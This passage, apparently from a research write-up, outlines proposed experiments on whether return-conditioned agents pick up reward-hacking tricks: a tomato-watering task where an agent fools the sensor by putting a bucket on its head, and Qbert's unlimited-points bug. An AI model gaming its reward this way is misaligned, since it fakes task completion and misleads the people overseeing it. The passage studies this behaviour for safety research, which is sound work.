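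Marks proposes experiments that would directly test the effect of rarity. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can instead put a bucket on its head, which makes every plant look watered. The human demonstrations never include this trick. Researchers would first check whether a return-conditioned agent avoids the bucket after offline training. They would then retrain it on its own episodes and measure how quickly the trick spreads, compared with agents trained by KL-penalised reward maximisation. Another test would use the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a pessimistic value-based method might also avoid the trick, so it would be worth including one.
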